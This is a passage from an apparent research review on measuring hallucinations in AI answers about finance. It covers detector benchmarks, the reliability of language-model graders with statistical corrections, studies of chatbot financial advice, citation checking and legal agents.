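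They ran six kinds of detector on the same answers with and without the extracted facts, and compared them using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let $TP$ be the number of grounded answers that the detector passes, $TN$ the hallucinated answers it flags, $FP$ the hallucinated answers it passes and $FN$ the grounded answers it flags. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

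The coefficient is 1 for a perfect detector, about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the labels, and −1 for one that is always wrong. It is more informative than F1 here because most of the answers are grounded. A detector that passed all 755 answers would have an F1 of 0.81, but its MCC would count as 0. The best F1 without the extracted facts was 0.863, only about 0.05 higher than that detector's.

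| Detector | MCC, text only | MCC, with extracted facts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, prompted to score answers | 0.505 | 0.205 | 59% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, prompted to score answers | 0.493 | 0.159 | 68% |
| Vectara, a trained classifier | 0.435 | 0.242 | 44% |
| Lynx 8B, a language model trained as a detector | 0.374 | 0.185 | 51% |
| LettuceDetect, which marks unsupported phrases | 0.343 | 0.054 | 84% |
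| Qwen embeddings, which measure similarity of meaning | 0.317 | 0.288 | 9% |
| Stella embeddings, also a measure of similarity | 0.304 | 0.264 | 13% |
| DeBERTa, which tests whether the text implies the answer | 0.177 | 0.117 | 34% |

Kumar and colleagues report that performance fell by 44–84%, which is true of five of the eight detectors. The two that only measure similarity hardly changed and ended up scoring higher than the rest, although a correlation of 0.288 is still weak. The extracted facts corrected 20 of the Qwen3 detector's verdicts but made 93 correct ones wrong. The most common error was a fact assigned to the wrong period. The prompted models tended to rely on a structured fact even when the prose contradicted it.

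The labels make this result harder to interpret. An answer counted as grounded only if both the text and the extracted fact behind it were correct, so a right answer with a faulty extracted fact could count as a hallucination. Kumar and colleagues also chose each detector's cut-off on the same 755 answers they used for scoring, which somewhat inflates all the detectors' scores. Neither point explains why the extra facts made most of the detectors so much worse. A bank that adds a knowledge graph to its chatbot should probably not give the graph's facts to the detector until someone has checked them.

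### Conversations and justified refusals

Bank customers often ask several questions in a row, and the bank's documents may not answer all of them. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses Korean conversations of four to eight turns, based on documents published by the country's financial supervisor and its consumer agency. GPT-4o wrote both the customer's and the assistant's turns. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then inserted errors, mostly by changing a few words, and people reviewed and revised the results. The test contains 404 faithful and 404 hallucinated samples.

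Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest F1, 0.860, when models judged only whether an answer was hallucinated. GPT-5 scored 0.823, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.674, almost exactly what a detector would score by flagging every answer.

Refusals were harder to judge. In some samples, Cho and colleagues replaced the useful passages with similar ones that lacked the answer, so the assistant was right to decline. In others, the answer was there and the assistant declined anyway. GPT-5 recognised 90.4% of the unjustified refusals but only 34.6% of the justified ones, presumably because it treated declining as a fault in itself. Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite problem, recognising 94.2% of the justified refusals and none of the unjustified ones. With only about 50 refusals of each kind, small differences between models mean little, but these are large. A bank that used GPT-5 in this way to screen its chatbot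 would block many correct statements that the documents do not contain the answer.

Cho and colleagues got better results by training Qwen3 8B on 2,624 further samples, with a short explanation of each verdict. The trained model recognised 84.6% of the justified refusals and 65.4% of the unjustified ones. Its overall accuracy on the four-way task was 89.6%, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5. But the same procedure produced both the training and test samples, so part of the gain may come from learning what the planted errors look like.

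### A separate check for each kind of claim

Most of these detectors treat a wrong date and a wrong profit margin alike. The checking system in *FinGround* sorts claims into six types and checks each type differently:

- It matches a reported number against the table cell it should have come from.
- For a claim about time, it extracts the period and compares it with the source.
- For a claim about a person or company, it identifies the name and checks the role.
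- For a comparison, such as growth over the previous year, it redoes the arithmetic.
- It looks up a cited regulation in a database of rules.
- For a derived measure, such as a profit margin, it picks a formula from a library of 47 and recalculates the result.

The test set, FinHalu, has 1,200 answers that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote from financial documents, so its errors are ones the models made themselves. Three financial experts labelled the 4,847 claims in these answers. Claims about derived measures were wrong or unsupported most often (28.4%), and regulatory claims least often (8.3%).

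The system's detector had an F1 of 91.4% overall, against 72.8% for SelfCheckGPT, a general method that samples several answers to the same question from a model and checks them for inconsistencies. On derived measures, the scores were 90.2% and 71.3%. The 91.4% figure uses GPT-4o's labels as the standard, and GPT-4o was also used to train the detector, but the score fell only to 90.8% against human labels on 200 examples. The detector was much weaker on near misses, catching 71.4% of wrong numbers that were within 5% of the right one. That result comes from 50 claims, but customers are least likely to notice these errors.

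*FinGround* also shows that a much lower hallucination rate can bring only a small gain in accuracy. On FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4o reasoning step by step had a hallucination rate of 18.6% and answered 73.4% of questions correctly. The full system cut the hallucination rate to 3.6%, but accuracy rose only to 75.1%. When the system deleted bad claims without replacing them, the hallucination rate was still 3.6%, but accuracy fell to 70.2%. An answer can give the wrong figure for the question, or no figure, even when every remaining claim matches the filing.

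### Why advice is a different test

PHANTOM and K-FinHallu use errors that a model was asked to produce. This guarantees enough examples of each kind, but the mix may not match the errors that occur in real use. Cho and colleagues checked this using 2,265 answers from a working Korean financial chatbot. Reviewers flagged 960 of the answers as faulty. Experts then examined 434 of those and confirmed 224 hallucinations, which suggests a rate of about 22% across all the answers. The table compares these hallucinations with the errors produced on request.

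| Kind of error | Planted in K-FinHallu (404) | Found in the working chatbot (224) |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the documents or the earlier conversation | 39% | 20% |
| Adds something the documents do not support | 19% | 37% |
| Does not address the question | 19% | 9% |
| Answers although the documents lack the answer | 10% | 29% |
| Refuses although the documents have the answer | 13% | 5% |

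Contradictions were about twice as common in the test as in the chatbot's answers, and answers with no basis in the documents were about a third as common. Cho and colleagues therefore present their test as a controlled stress test rather than a picture of ordinary use. Detection also depended on which model planted the errors. GPT-5 caught 82% of the irrelevant answers written by GPT-4o but only 41% of those written by Gemini, which tended to use a true but irrelevant fact from the same document.

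FinHalu and Kumar and colleagues' benchmark avoid this problem by using errors that models made unprompted. But like the others, they treat the source as correct, and sources contain errors too. For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, domain experts planted inconsistencies in long technical documents, and GPT-5 found 64% of them. It also found unplanted ones. The researchers judged 136 of its 196 suggestions on 50 scientific preprints to be real inconsistencies that the preprints' authors had missed. Audited company filings probably contain fewer errors, but companies do restate earlier figures. *FinGround* attributes 31% of its detector's false alarms to these restatements, where the original and corrected numbers both appear. It prefers the most recent filing and flags the conflict.

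The larger obstacle to using these tests for advice is that every item needs a single right answer. Zhang and colleagues remove any gap that a reader could reasonably fill in several ways. Kumar and colleagues told the model that wrote their questions to avoid anything that required inference or computation. These rules make sense for a test of reading, but they exclude questions such as whether a retired person should keep shares in a company whose debt falls due next year. A model could find every number in the filing and still give that person bad advice, and none of these benchmarks would detect the mistake.

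Some of the tests would penalise good advice. One of the errors that Cho and colleagues plant is the "subjective opinion", an evaluation or recommendation added to a neutral statement of fact without support in the documents. Counting this as an error is fair for a chatbot that should only report what a document contains, but nearly every recommendation from an adviser would count as an error too. Hedges such as "may" and "approximately", which a careful adviser uses often, account for 52% of the *FinGround* detector's false alarms.

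## How far can automatic graders be trusted?

Language models produced most of the verdicts behind the scores above, and people have checked only small samples of them. Valjakka and colleagues tested such verdicts on 900 answers. Three small models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) each answered the same 300 questions, drawn from three public test sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). One person labelled every answer for factual correctness, looking up details when the short reference answer did not settle them, and found hallucinations in 401. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and comparing the two sets of labels gave the kappa of 0.808 worked out earlier.

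### The same grader with a different instruction

Seven language models then graded the same answers twice with the reference answer in view, once instructed to grade faithfulness and once instructed to grade factual correctness. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the faithfulness instruction and the figure after it is for factual correctness. Kappa is averaged over the three answering models, and the percentages pool all 900 answers.

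| Grader | Kappa with the human labels | Correct answers flagged | Hallucinated answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 → 0.72 | 76% → 15% | 1% → 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 → 0.72 | 51% → 12% | 4% → 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 → 0.65 | 34% → 13% | 12% → 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 17% → 11% | 11% → 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 36% → 10% | 15% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 → 0.51 | 56% → 19% | 12% → 30% |
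| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 → 0.33 | 43% → 5% | 27% → 65% |

The two strongest graders differed most under the faithfulness instruction. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers from Mistral, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why, but GPT-5.4 may have applied the instruction literally. Under the factual-correctness instruction, the two were close, though still short of the agreement between two people. However, every grader missed more hallucinations under this instruction, and Llama missed nearly two thirds of them.

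The factual-correctness instruction was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have explained the improvement. To check, the researchers wrote a short version of that instruction and a version of the faithfulness instruction with a decision tree, then ran all four on GPT-5-mini. With both instructions short, switching from faithfulness to factual correctness raised kappa from 0.41 to 0.71. Adding the decision tree to the factual-correctness instruction raised kappa only to 0.74, and adding one to the faithfulness instruction lowered it from 0.41 to 0.31.

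Most of the errors are correct answers flagged as hallucinations because, as in the example of the cerulean sky, only the faithfulness criterion penalises a true detail that the reference leaves out. A grader that applies this criterion perfectly will flag every correct answer that contains more than the reference, which is most answers when the reference is a few words long. It will still catch every factual hallucination, because a correct reference cannot support a false claim.

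Valjakka and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting the elaboration from answers that both people had judged correct. For example, a model had named *The Catcher in the Rye* as J. D. Salinger's most famous novel and then described its publication and plot. GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness instruction, flagged the full answer but passed the title alone. Across 138 such answers, the deletions cut the average length from 48 words to 16 and the share flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%, so elaboration explains more than half of these false alarms.

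Older automatic methods did worse. ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in word sequences between an answer and its reference, missed 49% of the hallucinated answers even with a cut-off tuned on human labels. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, missed 31% and flagged 29% of the correct answers. An entailment model, trained to decide whether one text implies another, flagged 94% of the correct answers, and its average kappa was 0.04. The faithfulness formula predicts this result, because such a model more or less implements the formula.

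For a question about an annual report, many of these false alarms would be correct verdicts. But nobody labelled the 900 answers for faithfulness, so the experiment can't show how well the graders apply that criterion. With the factual-correctness instruction, three of the best graders disagreed with the human labels on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. That is a reason to worry about long answers such as investment memos, which are many times longer than 96 tokens.

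### When there is no reference answer

Even a short reference answer helps a grader a lot. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured this effect in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, using 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a given type is. They computed the right answers from a database of 45,441 device records, so correctness did not depend on anyone's judgment. Six systems built on one small model wrote 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. Three graders judged these answers with the computed answer, with only the passages and database queries that the system had used, or with neither. The table gives each grader's agreement with the computed truth, measured by kappa.

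| Grader | Computed answer | Retrieved material | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

When Claude Opus had the computed answer, it only had to compare two results and was almost perfect. When it had neither, it rejected 30.7% of the correct answers and accepted 11.1% of the wrong ones. It matched the truth on 84.9% of answers, but a grader that rejected everything would have matched on 79.6%. On a second run, 97.3% of its verdicts stayed the same, so repeating the grading would not have revealed these errors.

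An accurate overall score can also hide a grader's errors. With the retrieved material, Claude Opus put the systems' accuracy at 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure, but it rejected about 310 correct answers and accepted about 320 wrong ones. These errors cancelled only because wrong answers were much more common than right ones, so the same grader's estimate would be badly off on a set with a different mix. The small graders also got the ranking wrong. With neither aid, both put the system that looked nothing up in first place, although it was right only 4.2% of the time.

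Claude Opus was worst at spotting wrong answers that came from a database query. When it couldn't see the query, it accepted 46.6% of them, compared with 6% to 11% of wrong answers from systems that searched only text. It still accepted 26.0% after seeing the query and its results. A calculated margin or growth rate in a financial answer may cause the same problem.

Han and colleagues conclude that evaluation of this kind needs computed reference answers. That is probably too pessimistic for a question about one filing. A grader can't verify a median over hundreds of papers from eight passages, but with the whole annual report it has the information to check a reported figure. Even with the passages, though, Claude Opus accepted 30.0% of the wrong answers to questions about a single paper. Papers report results for many devices, and a figure for the wrong device looks plausible, much as a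 figure for the wrong year or business segment does in a filing.

The problem is worse for advice, because nobody can compute whether a retired person should keep the shares. A grader's verdict on that advice is another language model's judgment of how plausible it is. The verdict may well correlate with quality, but the evaluator cannot find out how strongly without an independent standard.

### Other answers in view

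Graders often see more than the answer they are judging, such as competing answers or, when several AI agents worked on a question, the discussion between them. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six graders rate the same answer from 1 to 5, once alone and once next to responses attributed to six named people. Those responses were all correct, all wrong or evenly mixed.

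Seeing other responses alongside the one being rated changed the graders' ratings, but not always in the same direction. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings next to correct responses and lower ratings next to wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5 7B's ratings barely changed. The opposite pattern could be a contrast effect, in which a decent answer looks better beside six bad ones, but the study did not test that. Averaging the graders' ratings would hide these shifts without removing their cause. A model's score could also change because the evaluator showed the grader different responses alongside the model's own.

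The four small open-weight graders agreed poorly even when they saw only the answer. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two graders, was 0.235. They gave a known correct answer a 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time. This rose to 97.5% when the prompt included the reference, but the answer they were rating was then apparently the reference itself, so the higher figure mainly shows that they can recognise matching text.

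### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If people have labelled a sample, an evaluator can estimate how often the grader makes each kind of mistake and adjust for it. Let $h$ be the true share of hallucinated answers and $o$ the share that the grader flags. Let $f$ be the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate) and $m$ the share of hallucinated answers that it misses (the false-negative rate). The flags come from hallucinated answers that the grader catches and correct answers that it flags by mistake:

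$$o = h(1-m) + (1-h)f$$

Solving for $h$ gives

$$h = \frac{o-f}{1-f-m}$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the accuracy scores that language models give. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version used here, which estimates a failure rate.

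Take GPT-5-mini with the factual-correctness instruction. In Valjakka and colleagues' main experiment it wrongly flagged 58 of 499 correct answers and missed 66 of 401 hallucinated ones, so $f = 0.116$ and $m = 0.165$. Suppose a bank runs this grader on 10,000 new answers and it flags 20% of them. Then

$$h = \frac{0.200 - 0.116}{1 - 0.116 - 0.165} = \frac{0.084}{0.719} \approx 0.117$$

The true rate is about 12%, not 20%. Had the grader flagged 12%, nearly all the flags would have been false alarms.

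Yet on the original 900 answers, the same grader's raw rate was 43.7%, very close to the true 44.6%. Its false alarms and missed hallucinations cancel out when about 41% of answers are hallucinated. The raw rate is too high when fewer answers are hallucinated and too low when more are. A benchmark full of planted errors can therefore make a grader look unbiased even if it would greatly overstate the hallucination rate of a good chatbot.

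The corrected rate is less precise when fewer answers are labelled by hand. With all 900 hand-labelled answers, the 95% confidence interval for the bank's rate runs from about 8% to 15%. With only 100, split evenly between correct and hallucinated answers, it would run from roughly 1% to 23%.

### When the correction breaks down

The denominator, $1-f-m$, measures how well the grader separates correct answers from hallucinated ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. Since the formula divides by it, a weak grader magnifies every error in the inputs. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate would move the estimate by 1.4 points for GPT-5-mini in the example, 4.4 points for GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness instruction, and 21 points for the entailment model.

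Corrected estimates can even fall below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to recommendations from a film catalogue, with only three labelled examples of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The formula also can't correct for a grader that flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader reported no defects where human reviewers had confirmed 23, so the corrected rate could only be zero or less.

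A less visible problem arises when an evaluator measures the grader's mistakes on one model's answers and uses them to correct another model's results. GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 6% of Gemma's correct answers but 22% of Mistral's. Correcting the bank's observed rate of 20% gives an estimated true rate of 19% with Gemma's error rates, but an impossible −3% with Mistral's.

A grader that judges one model's answers less accurately than another's can reverse a comparison between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Two graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and their raw verdicts put Gemma 12 to 13 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened the gap to 22 to 33 points, with confidence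 intervals that excluded a tie. Correcting each model with its own error rates gave intervals too wide to show which was better.

It is sometimes hard to avoid applying a grader's error rates to kinds of cases they weren't measured on. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The hand-labelled sample used to measure the model's error rates contained no pairs in which both comments came from people. The study applied the rates to such pairs anyway, and it calls the assumption that they carry over plausible but untested.

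Sometimes an evaluator does better to ignore the grader and use only the human labels. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a grader that is equally accurate on correct and hallucinated answers must be right at least 85% of the time to improve on the labels alone, even with unlimited answers to grade. The 85% threshold is for the best case, when half the answers are hallucinated. If only 5% are, the grader must be right about 96% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

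### What to check before using a grader

The labelled sample should come from the models and the kind of questions that the evaluator wants to score, with enough correct and hallucinated answers to estimate both error rates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it took about 200 labels to narrow the confidence interval to ten points wide. Labellers should not see the grader's verdict first. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls labels towards the grader's verdict. All of this assumes that qualified people would agree on the labels, but they may disagree when labelling a recommendation.

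The evaluator also has to write the criterion down, including how to grade a true claim that is not in the document, and give people and graders the same wording. High agreement among graders cannot replace a written criterion, because they may all be applying the wrong one. Running graders from several model families on the same material is still useful if each one's results are reported separately. If GPT-5.4 flags 76% of the correct answers and Claude Opus 17%, the average describes neither grader, but the gap strongly suggests that the instruction is ambiguous.

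Finally, the results should include both error rates for each model, with the counts behind them. For a bank, a false alarm blocks a useful answer and a miss lets a wrong one reach a customer, and a single agreement figure does not show which error is occurring. If $1-f-m$ is close to zero, or differs a lot between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable estimate.

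## What changes when the task is open-ended advice?

Most people who want financial advice describe their situation and ask what to do, such as which of several debts to pay off first, without pasting an annual report into the prompt. An evaluator then has no fixed document to compare the answer with. The evaluator can instead list what a good answer must contain, or make the model cite its own sources and check whether they support its claims. These approaches catch different faults, because an answer can leave out the most important point without making any false claims.

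### The Saturn study

Saturn, a UK-based company that sells software to financial advisers, judged chatbots in *Artificial Authority* (2026) by whether their answers contained everything essential. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, Saturn had an experienced paraplanner (someone who researches and writes up recommendations for an adviser) test 18 models on 121 real-world questions about money, including debts, student loans, mortgages, pensions, inheritance tax and retirement. Each model answered every question five times because its answer could change between attempts, giving 10,890 responses in total.

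An answer passed only if it contained every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential. The 17 current models passed 43% of the time on average (Saturn left a retired model out of the headline figures). The best, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61% of the time, as Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. On hard questions, which combined several tax rules and needed precise figures, the average fell to 12%, and Claude Opus 5 passed 33% of the time. Even on the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation, the average was only 54%. Free models passed 37% of the time and paid ones 51%.

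The drop from 54% to 12% could reflect longer lists of essential points rather than much weaker knowledge of the hard topics. All-or-nothing scoring penalises long lists of essential points just as it penalises long answers. A model with a 90% chance of including each point would pass 53% of the time on a hypothetical list of six points and 12% of the time on a list of twenty. To judge whether 43% is low, a reader would need to know how often human advisers' written answers pass the same test.

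Saturn set the standard for passing and benefits from a low pass rate, since its customers compete with free chatbots. In its summary of the study, Saturn also asks whether a shift from "excessive regulation" to guardrails on language models would help more people get advice. None of this makes the figures wrong.

### Omission against fabrication

Professional Adviser's headline, *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026), fairly summarizes Saturn's own wording, but the 57% includes incomplete answers as well as false ones. Randall gives the main causes as shares of the failures. The last column of the table multiplies these shares by 57%, assuming that Saturn assigned each failed answer a single cause.

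| Cause of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Out-of-date rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 36.1% | 20.6% |

Invented rules, the errors most people would think of as hallucinations, account for only about 3.5% of answers. Answers that left something out account for nearly a third. The last row is probably a mixture, because AiF's *Saturn*, a Russian newspaper report, mentions miscalculations, missing warnings about risk and failures to allow for coming tax changes. The share of answers containing an invented rule could be higher than 3.5%, because an answer that invented a rule and missed a deadline may be counted only as a missed deadline.

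A grader could catch some errors in pension and debt advice by checking each answer one claim at a time. One answer about a pension would have exposed the customer to a tax charge of up to £17,500 for an unauthorised payment, which is money taken out of a pension in a way the tax rules do not allow. Mint describes this answer alongside the invented rules, and AiF identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5. A grader with access to the tax rules could catch this kind of error. The same method could catch two errors reported in Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money*. One model claimed that a graduate could halt her student loan payments by moving abroad, when moving could raise them. A Gemini model told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect their credit score.

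Asked which debts to pay first, a free model recommended starting with the highest interest rate. By Mint's account, it did not mention that unpaid rent or council tax (a local tax on homes) can have far more serious consequences than an expensive credit card balance. Every claim in that answer could be true, so it could get a perfect score for precision. F1@K would not reveal the problem either, because its recall depends on how many supported claims an answer contains, not which ones. Adding correct interest calculations would raise the score even if the answer never mentioned eviction.

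AiF describes the same answer as advice to stop paying rent and council tax and put the money towards the loan, which would be a harmful recommendation rather than an oversight. But both accounts may describe the same words, since a customer told only to start with the most expensive debt could reasonably conclude that they can put off paying the rent. An omission can do as much damage as a made-up claim, and it is harder for the customer to notice because there is no false statement to look up.

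A model can pass a checklist of essential points more often by adding every possible warning, which makes the one urgent point easy to miss. Counting false claims, on the other hand, rewards saying little. It is probably sensible to publish both the rate of answers with a false claim and the rate with an essential omission, although deciding what is essential takes professional judgment.

In the MIT Sloan School of Management article *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey looks at the course of action that models recommend and reaches a more favorable conclusion. The models encourage people to save more, diversify and take less risk as they age, although they often adjust poorly to shocks such as unemployment and let portfolios drift. An answer that recommends a sensible savings plan but omits a tax deadline could easily do well on this measure and fail Saturn's.

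### Checking the model's own citations

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, instruct the model to cite a source for every factual claim. They then check the citations instead of using a list of essentials. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, medicine and research, 200 on coding, and none on finance. Most of the legal questions come from an existing research set, the medical ones from published guidelines, and the research ones from the abstracts of scientific papers, half of which have few citations. One legal question is whether a court may hear testimony that a mechanic, on trial for assault, had planned to visit his mother 1,000 miles away.

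People who want advice usually ask more than one question, so a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-ups. The evaluation samples up to five cited claims from each answer on law, medicine or research. A grader running on GPT-5-mini then searches for each cited source and reads its full text, including PDFs, where it can. It checks separately whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

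The second check catches errors that the first would miss. For example, one claim cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and said the set covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

The grader counts partial support as no support. In the legal questions, a wrong year or page number is enough to fail a citation, even if the point of law is right. Admitting uncertainty does not count as a hallucination. Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the grader judges each answer as a whole and fails any that installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

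The table gives hallucination rates for two models with and without web search. The first three rows are percentages of claims, while the coding row is a percentage of answers.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
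| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Fan and colleagues report a hallucination rate of about 30% for the best system with web search, Claude Opus 4.5, and 60% for the same model without it, though GPT-5.2 did somewhat better without search. The average mixes claims with whole answers, so 30% is not the chance that any given statement is wrong. Search helped a great deal in research and medicine but much less in law, where GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly. Both models date from late 2025 and stronger ones have replaced them, so the pattern of errors is probably more informative now than the rates.

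Search fixed most of the bad references but left many descriptions of the sources wrong. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Claude's share of unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues think the models likely differ because they cite different kinds of sources. Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models could not open. If so, part of Claude's advantage comes from choosing sources that are easier to describe correctly. Someone asking about pension tax might still find a vague citation of the official rules more useful than an accurate citation of an encyclopedia.

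In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues argue that a model builds on its own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references in later turns, but most of the other models they checked repeated less than 10% of theirs. Repeated references are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. In coding the rate fell, apparently because users start with a broad request and then ask about one function. In a conversation about money, the rate could rise or fall, depending on whether the customer keeps adding circumstances or narrows the question.

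In a smaller experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer when asked about made-up artworks and papers. The models were more likely to invent details about real but obscure ones, perhaps because they had seen just enough about them to guess. An unusual pension rule is more like the obscure papers than the made-up ones, so models may invent details about it too.

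### How good is the HalluHard grader?

To test the grader, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table compares the two students' labels with each other, and the labels from three automatic graders with those the students agreed on.

| Comparison | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
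| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's grader with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

SAFE, the earlier search-based grader, sees only the snippets that a search engine returns, which probably explains why it does worst on the second check. But raw agreement may make all three graders look better than they are. If claims in the ten answers failed the second check as often as Claude's did without search, a program that marked every claim as a failure would have agreed with the students about 84% of the time. The sample also contains no legal or medical answers, and ten answers are too few to distinguish 87.9% from 84.9% with any confidence.

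The method has a bigger gap when the task is advice, because the grader extracts only cited claims, and a recommendation such as "pay the council tax first" may well have no citation. A model could cite the council tax rules perfectly, draw the wrong conclusion from them, and still have a hallucination rate of zero.

Citation support can also worsen as accuracy improves. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test of 4,326 Google searches by the AI company Oumi. When Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of correct AI summaries rose from 85% to 91%. But the linked pages did not fully support 56% of those correct summaries, up from 37%. Multiplying these rates shows that summaries that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% of the total to about 40%. Oumi used its own model to check the links, and Google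 disputes the study.

### OpenAI's high-stakes figure

On May 5, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. According to its announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

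OpenAI described these as internal evaluations. Its announcement does not give the number of prompts, the definition of a hallucinated claim, the identity of the grader or the rate for either model. The 52.5% fall could therefore be from 40% of claims to 19%, or from 2% to just under 1%. The announcement also gives no separate figure for finance.

It is also unclear whether "fewer" means fewer hallucinated claims per answer or a smaller share of all claims. This matters because the same announcement describes the new model's answers as tighter and less verbose. If they contained 30% fewer claims, a 52.5% fall in the number of hallucinated claims would be only a 32% fall in the rate. Shorter answers might also leave out more, which neither figure would measure. Separately, if users flagged conversations because an older model had made mistakes in them, almost any other model would look better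 on those conversations because it would make different mistakes.

None of this is a reason to doubt the improvement, but even a large fall in invented claims might hardly change Saturn's results. Cutting the invented rules in the table above by 52.5% would raise the average pass rate by less than two points, from 43% to about 45%, if every repaired answer then passed. The true effect could be larger, because miscalculations and out-of-date rules are also false claims, but reducing false claims would not fix omissions, such as a missing deadline.

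### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

So far, this report has treated answers as right or wrong, either as a whole or claim by claim. Advice can also be right for the wrong reason. A model might tell a customer to pay council tax before a credit card bill because council tax carries a higher interest rate. The recommendation is sensible but the reason is false, and a customer who applies the same reasoning to rent may fall behind on it.

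In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in Chinese law. They tested legal agents, which are models that plan a series of steps and use tools such as statute search. A language model graded the whole record of each attempt, including intermediate steps, against a checklist that legal experts had reviewed. The grader looked for 19 kinds of substantive legal error, such as an invented statute or a wrong deadline, and 8 kinds of procedural error, such as misreading a search result or concluding too early.

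Among the attempts that reached the correct answer, an average of 68% contained at least one substantive error and 37% at least one procedural error. The substantive error rate varied little between systems, from 61% to 78%, but the procedural error rate ranged from 7% to 85% depending on the model and agent software. Zhou and colleagues conclude that accuracy on such questions does not reliably indicate sound legal reasoning.

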